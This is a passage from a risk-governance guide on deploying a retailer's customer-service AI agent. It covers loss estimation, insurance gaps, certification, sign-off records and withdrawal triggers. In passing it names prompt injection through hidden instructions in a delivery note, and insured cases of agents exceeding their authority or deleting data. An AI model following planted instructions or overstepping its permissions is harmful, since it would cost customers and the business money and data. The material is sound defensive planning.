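An analyst can break down the number of loss events into how often a threat occurs and what share of the time it succeeds, which helps to show what each safeguard does. Keeping strangers' text away from an agent reduces the number of attacks, a check in code reduces the share that succeed, and a spending limit reduces the loss from each successful attack.

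The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies the method to a hypothetical agent that checks 500 vendors a day for security problems and emails them about what it finds. It assumes that 0.5% of these checks lead to a damaging email, such as one that sounds like blackmail, and that each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It estimates a yearly loss of $6 million to $12 million without safeguards.

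The estimate mistakenly uses 2.5 bad emails a week, when an error rate of 0.5% in 500 daily checks gives 2.5 a day. Even at the weekly rate, the estimate's own figures give a yearly loss of $6.5 million to $32.5 million. At the daily rate, the loss would be about $46 million to $228 million.

The 0.5% is also an assumption, which is harder to fix than the arithmetic. A company can often estimate the size of a loss from a refund limit or the number of records an agent can read. But it seldom has enough data to estimate how often an agent will cause a serious loss, because such losses are rare and agents change frequently.

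The estimated effect of safeguards can be just as uncertain. In the example, the main safeguards are requiring a person to click "send" and using a fresh session, without untrusted text, for the email. The FAIR Institute estimates that they reduce the yearly loss from $12 million to less than $50,000, a cut of more than 99.5%. If they stopped only 13.6% of the loss, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about $10.4 million would remain. People may read a legal email more carefully than a command, so the true figure is probably in between. Even at the lower rate, the safeguards would save about $1.6 million and cost only $80,000, so they would be worth buying. FAIR is therefore more reliable for deciding whether to buy a safeguard than for showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

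The retailer would have the same difficulty with a large data leak. Suppose a leak through the agent cost $600,000, as in the earlier example of a help-desk breach. If this happened once in ten years, the expected loss would be $60,000 a year. If it happened once in a century, the expected loss would be $6,000 a year. The retailer has no data to show which rate is right, so it should try both and see whether its decision changes. It should also ask whether it could pay $600,000 next month, because a single leak could bankrupt it even if the expected annual loss is small. If it could not pay, it needs a hard control that limits the size of a leak, such as a cap on how many orders the agent can look up in an hour.

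### What insurance can and cannot cover

A company's existing insurance may no longer cover an AI agent's remaining risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes generative AI claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability insurance. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that these can include claims over what a chatbot tells someone. ISO's definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers trained models that can create text, so it would include the retailer's agent.

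The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions, and that no leading court case had tested AI exclusions. Other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, may still cover a business interruption involving AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

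In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that many companies have lost insurance cover without noticing. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it benefits from such concern. Even so, a company can easily check by comparing its renewal with last year's policy.

Cyber insurance also has gaps. Infosecurity Magazine points out that policies are often worded to cover harm by an intruder, so they might not pay if a company's own agent deletes data with valid credentials. A policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for AI claims. Some insurers exclude failures that affect many customers at once, which could happen if a widely used model malfunctioned.

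New insurance policies address some of these gaps. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell one to small and medium American businesses from January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it is meant to cover incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Munich Re insures companies that build AI models and companies that use them. The specialist insurer Armilla tests a model before covering it, and does not cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications.

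The AIUC-1 standard links insurance to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 on the theory that safer agents should get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do (Fortune, 2025). According to the auditing firm Schellman, the standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact, and requires new tests every quarter. Early adopters include the customer-service software company Intercom and the voice company ElevenLabs, according to LRQA, another assessment firm. ElevenLabs obtained a policy that covers its agents' actions when customers use them. Its certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

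The certificate is useful evidence, but AIUC has a financial stake in the result. It runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and has an insurance business, while Schellman collects and audits evidence. Losing money on claims would give AIUC a reason to test strictly, but selling certificates gives it a reason to pass its clients. The standard is too new to have a long claims record that would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. A vendor's certificate also does not cover the permissions that the retailer gives the product.

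Even a good insurance policy pays only after something has gone wrong, and it cannot make leaked addresses private again. With a $500,000 limit, the retailer would still have to pay $100,000 after the $600,000 leak, and a month of mistaken refunds would probably fall below the deductible. Insurance can help the retailer survive a large loss, but it does not make the loss less likely, so the assessor should not lower the agent's risk rating because of it.

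### A fixed workflow, or no automation

Before accepting the remaining risk, the company should check whether it needs an agent. The FAIR Institute distinguishes an agent, which has a defined goal, from a workflow, which has a defined process.

For refunds, the retailer could build a form where the customer chooses an order and a reason. Ordinary code would check the deadline and any earlier refunds, then pay. A language model without access to the payment tool could still sort written complaints into categories for employees. A delivery note with hidden instructions would have no effect because no model would read it. However, customers with unusual problems would not find a suitable option and would have to wait for an employee.

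The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of automating them. If many customers only want to know where their parcel is, the retailer could send them a tracking message whenever it moves. The agent would then handle fewer orders.

Some work should stay with people. A customer's report of an injury from a faulty kettle, for example, is rare and serious enough that an employee should handle it from the start. The retailer's choices might be as follows.

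| Task | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | Tracking messages, with the agent for remaining questions | Code restricts the agent to the customer's own orders |
| Refunds up to $50 | Agent or form | The payment code limits the loss |
| Refunds from $50 to $200 | Agent drafts, employee approves | There are few enough to read properly |
| Email changes | Account page | A takeover has no loss ceiling |
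| Reports of injury | Employee | A mistake could cause further harm |

### Who signs, and what the record should contain

The person who signs should have the authority to accept the loss and switch the agent off. At the retailer, the head of customer support could sign for order questions and small refunds. The chief executive or the board should decide whether to accept the risk of a $600,000 leak. The developers should not sign alone, because they may be under pressure to launch.

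IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore shows one way to divide responsibility for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for the agent's responsible use and confirms that there is enough human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and the employees who use the drafts must check them. The retailer's security and legal staff could advise in a similar way, and any disagreement could be recorded so that the signer cannot later claim that nobody objected.

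The record should allow someone outside the project to understand the decision. It should contain:

- the versions of the model, prompt and tools, with every permission
- the permitted actions and the hard limits on each
- the test results, including the number of tests and the failures
- the credit given to each safeguard and the evidence for it
- the estimated losses, with guesses clearly marked
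- the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them
- the insurance limits and exclusions that apply
- the date when the approval expires and the events that would end it sooner

The signer should also state exactly what they accept. A head of support might write: "I accept up to $7,500 a month in mistaken refunds from ordinary errors. The agent may not change account emails." A signature under "medium risk" would be much less useful because people could later disagree about what it allowed.

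### When to withdraw the agent

Before launch, while nobody yet depends on the agent, the company should decide what would make it withdraw the agent. The company can often disable one tool and leave the rest running.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A customer sees another customer's data | Disable the order lookup at once |
| Automatic refunds reach the hourly limit | The payment code stops them until an employee finds the cause |
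| Reviewers miss more than one in five planted errors | Stop refunds above $50 until approval works better |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Let the agent only draft replies until it passes the tests again |
| The insurer adds an AI exclusion | The signer decides again whether the company can bear the loss |

IMDA also recommends that software deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. Otherwise, an agent could have more freedom overnight, when its reviewers are off work.

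A company can realistically withdraw its agent only if it has another way to serve customers. Replacing the retailer's agent completely would take about 50 full-time employees, and the retailer has only one or two for the conversations that the agent hands over. Its fallback therefore has to be the refund form, the account page and a longer wait for everyone else. The retailer should practice working without the agent for a few hours each quarter, partly because, as IMDA warns, employees can forget how to do work that an agent normally does.

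The person who signed the original approval should also approve any restart, after seeing what caused the problem and what has changed. Otherwise, the support team may turn the agent back on just to clear the queue.
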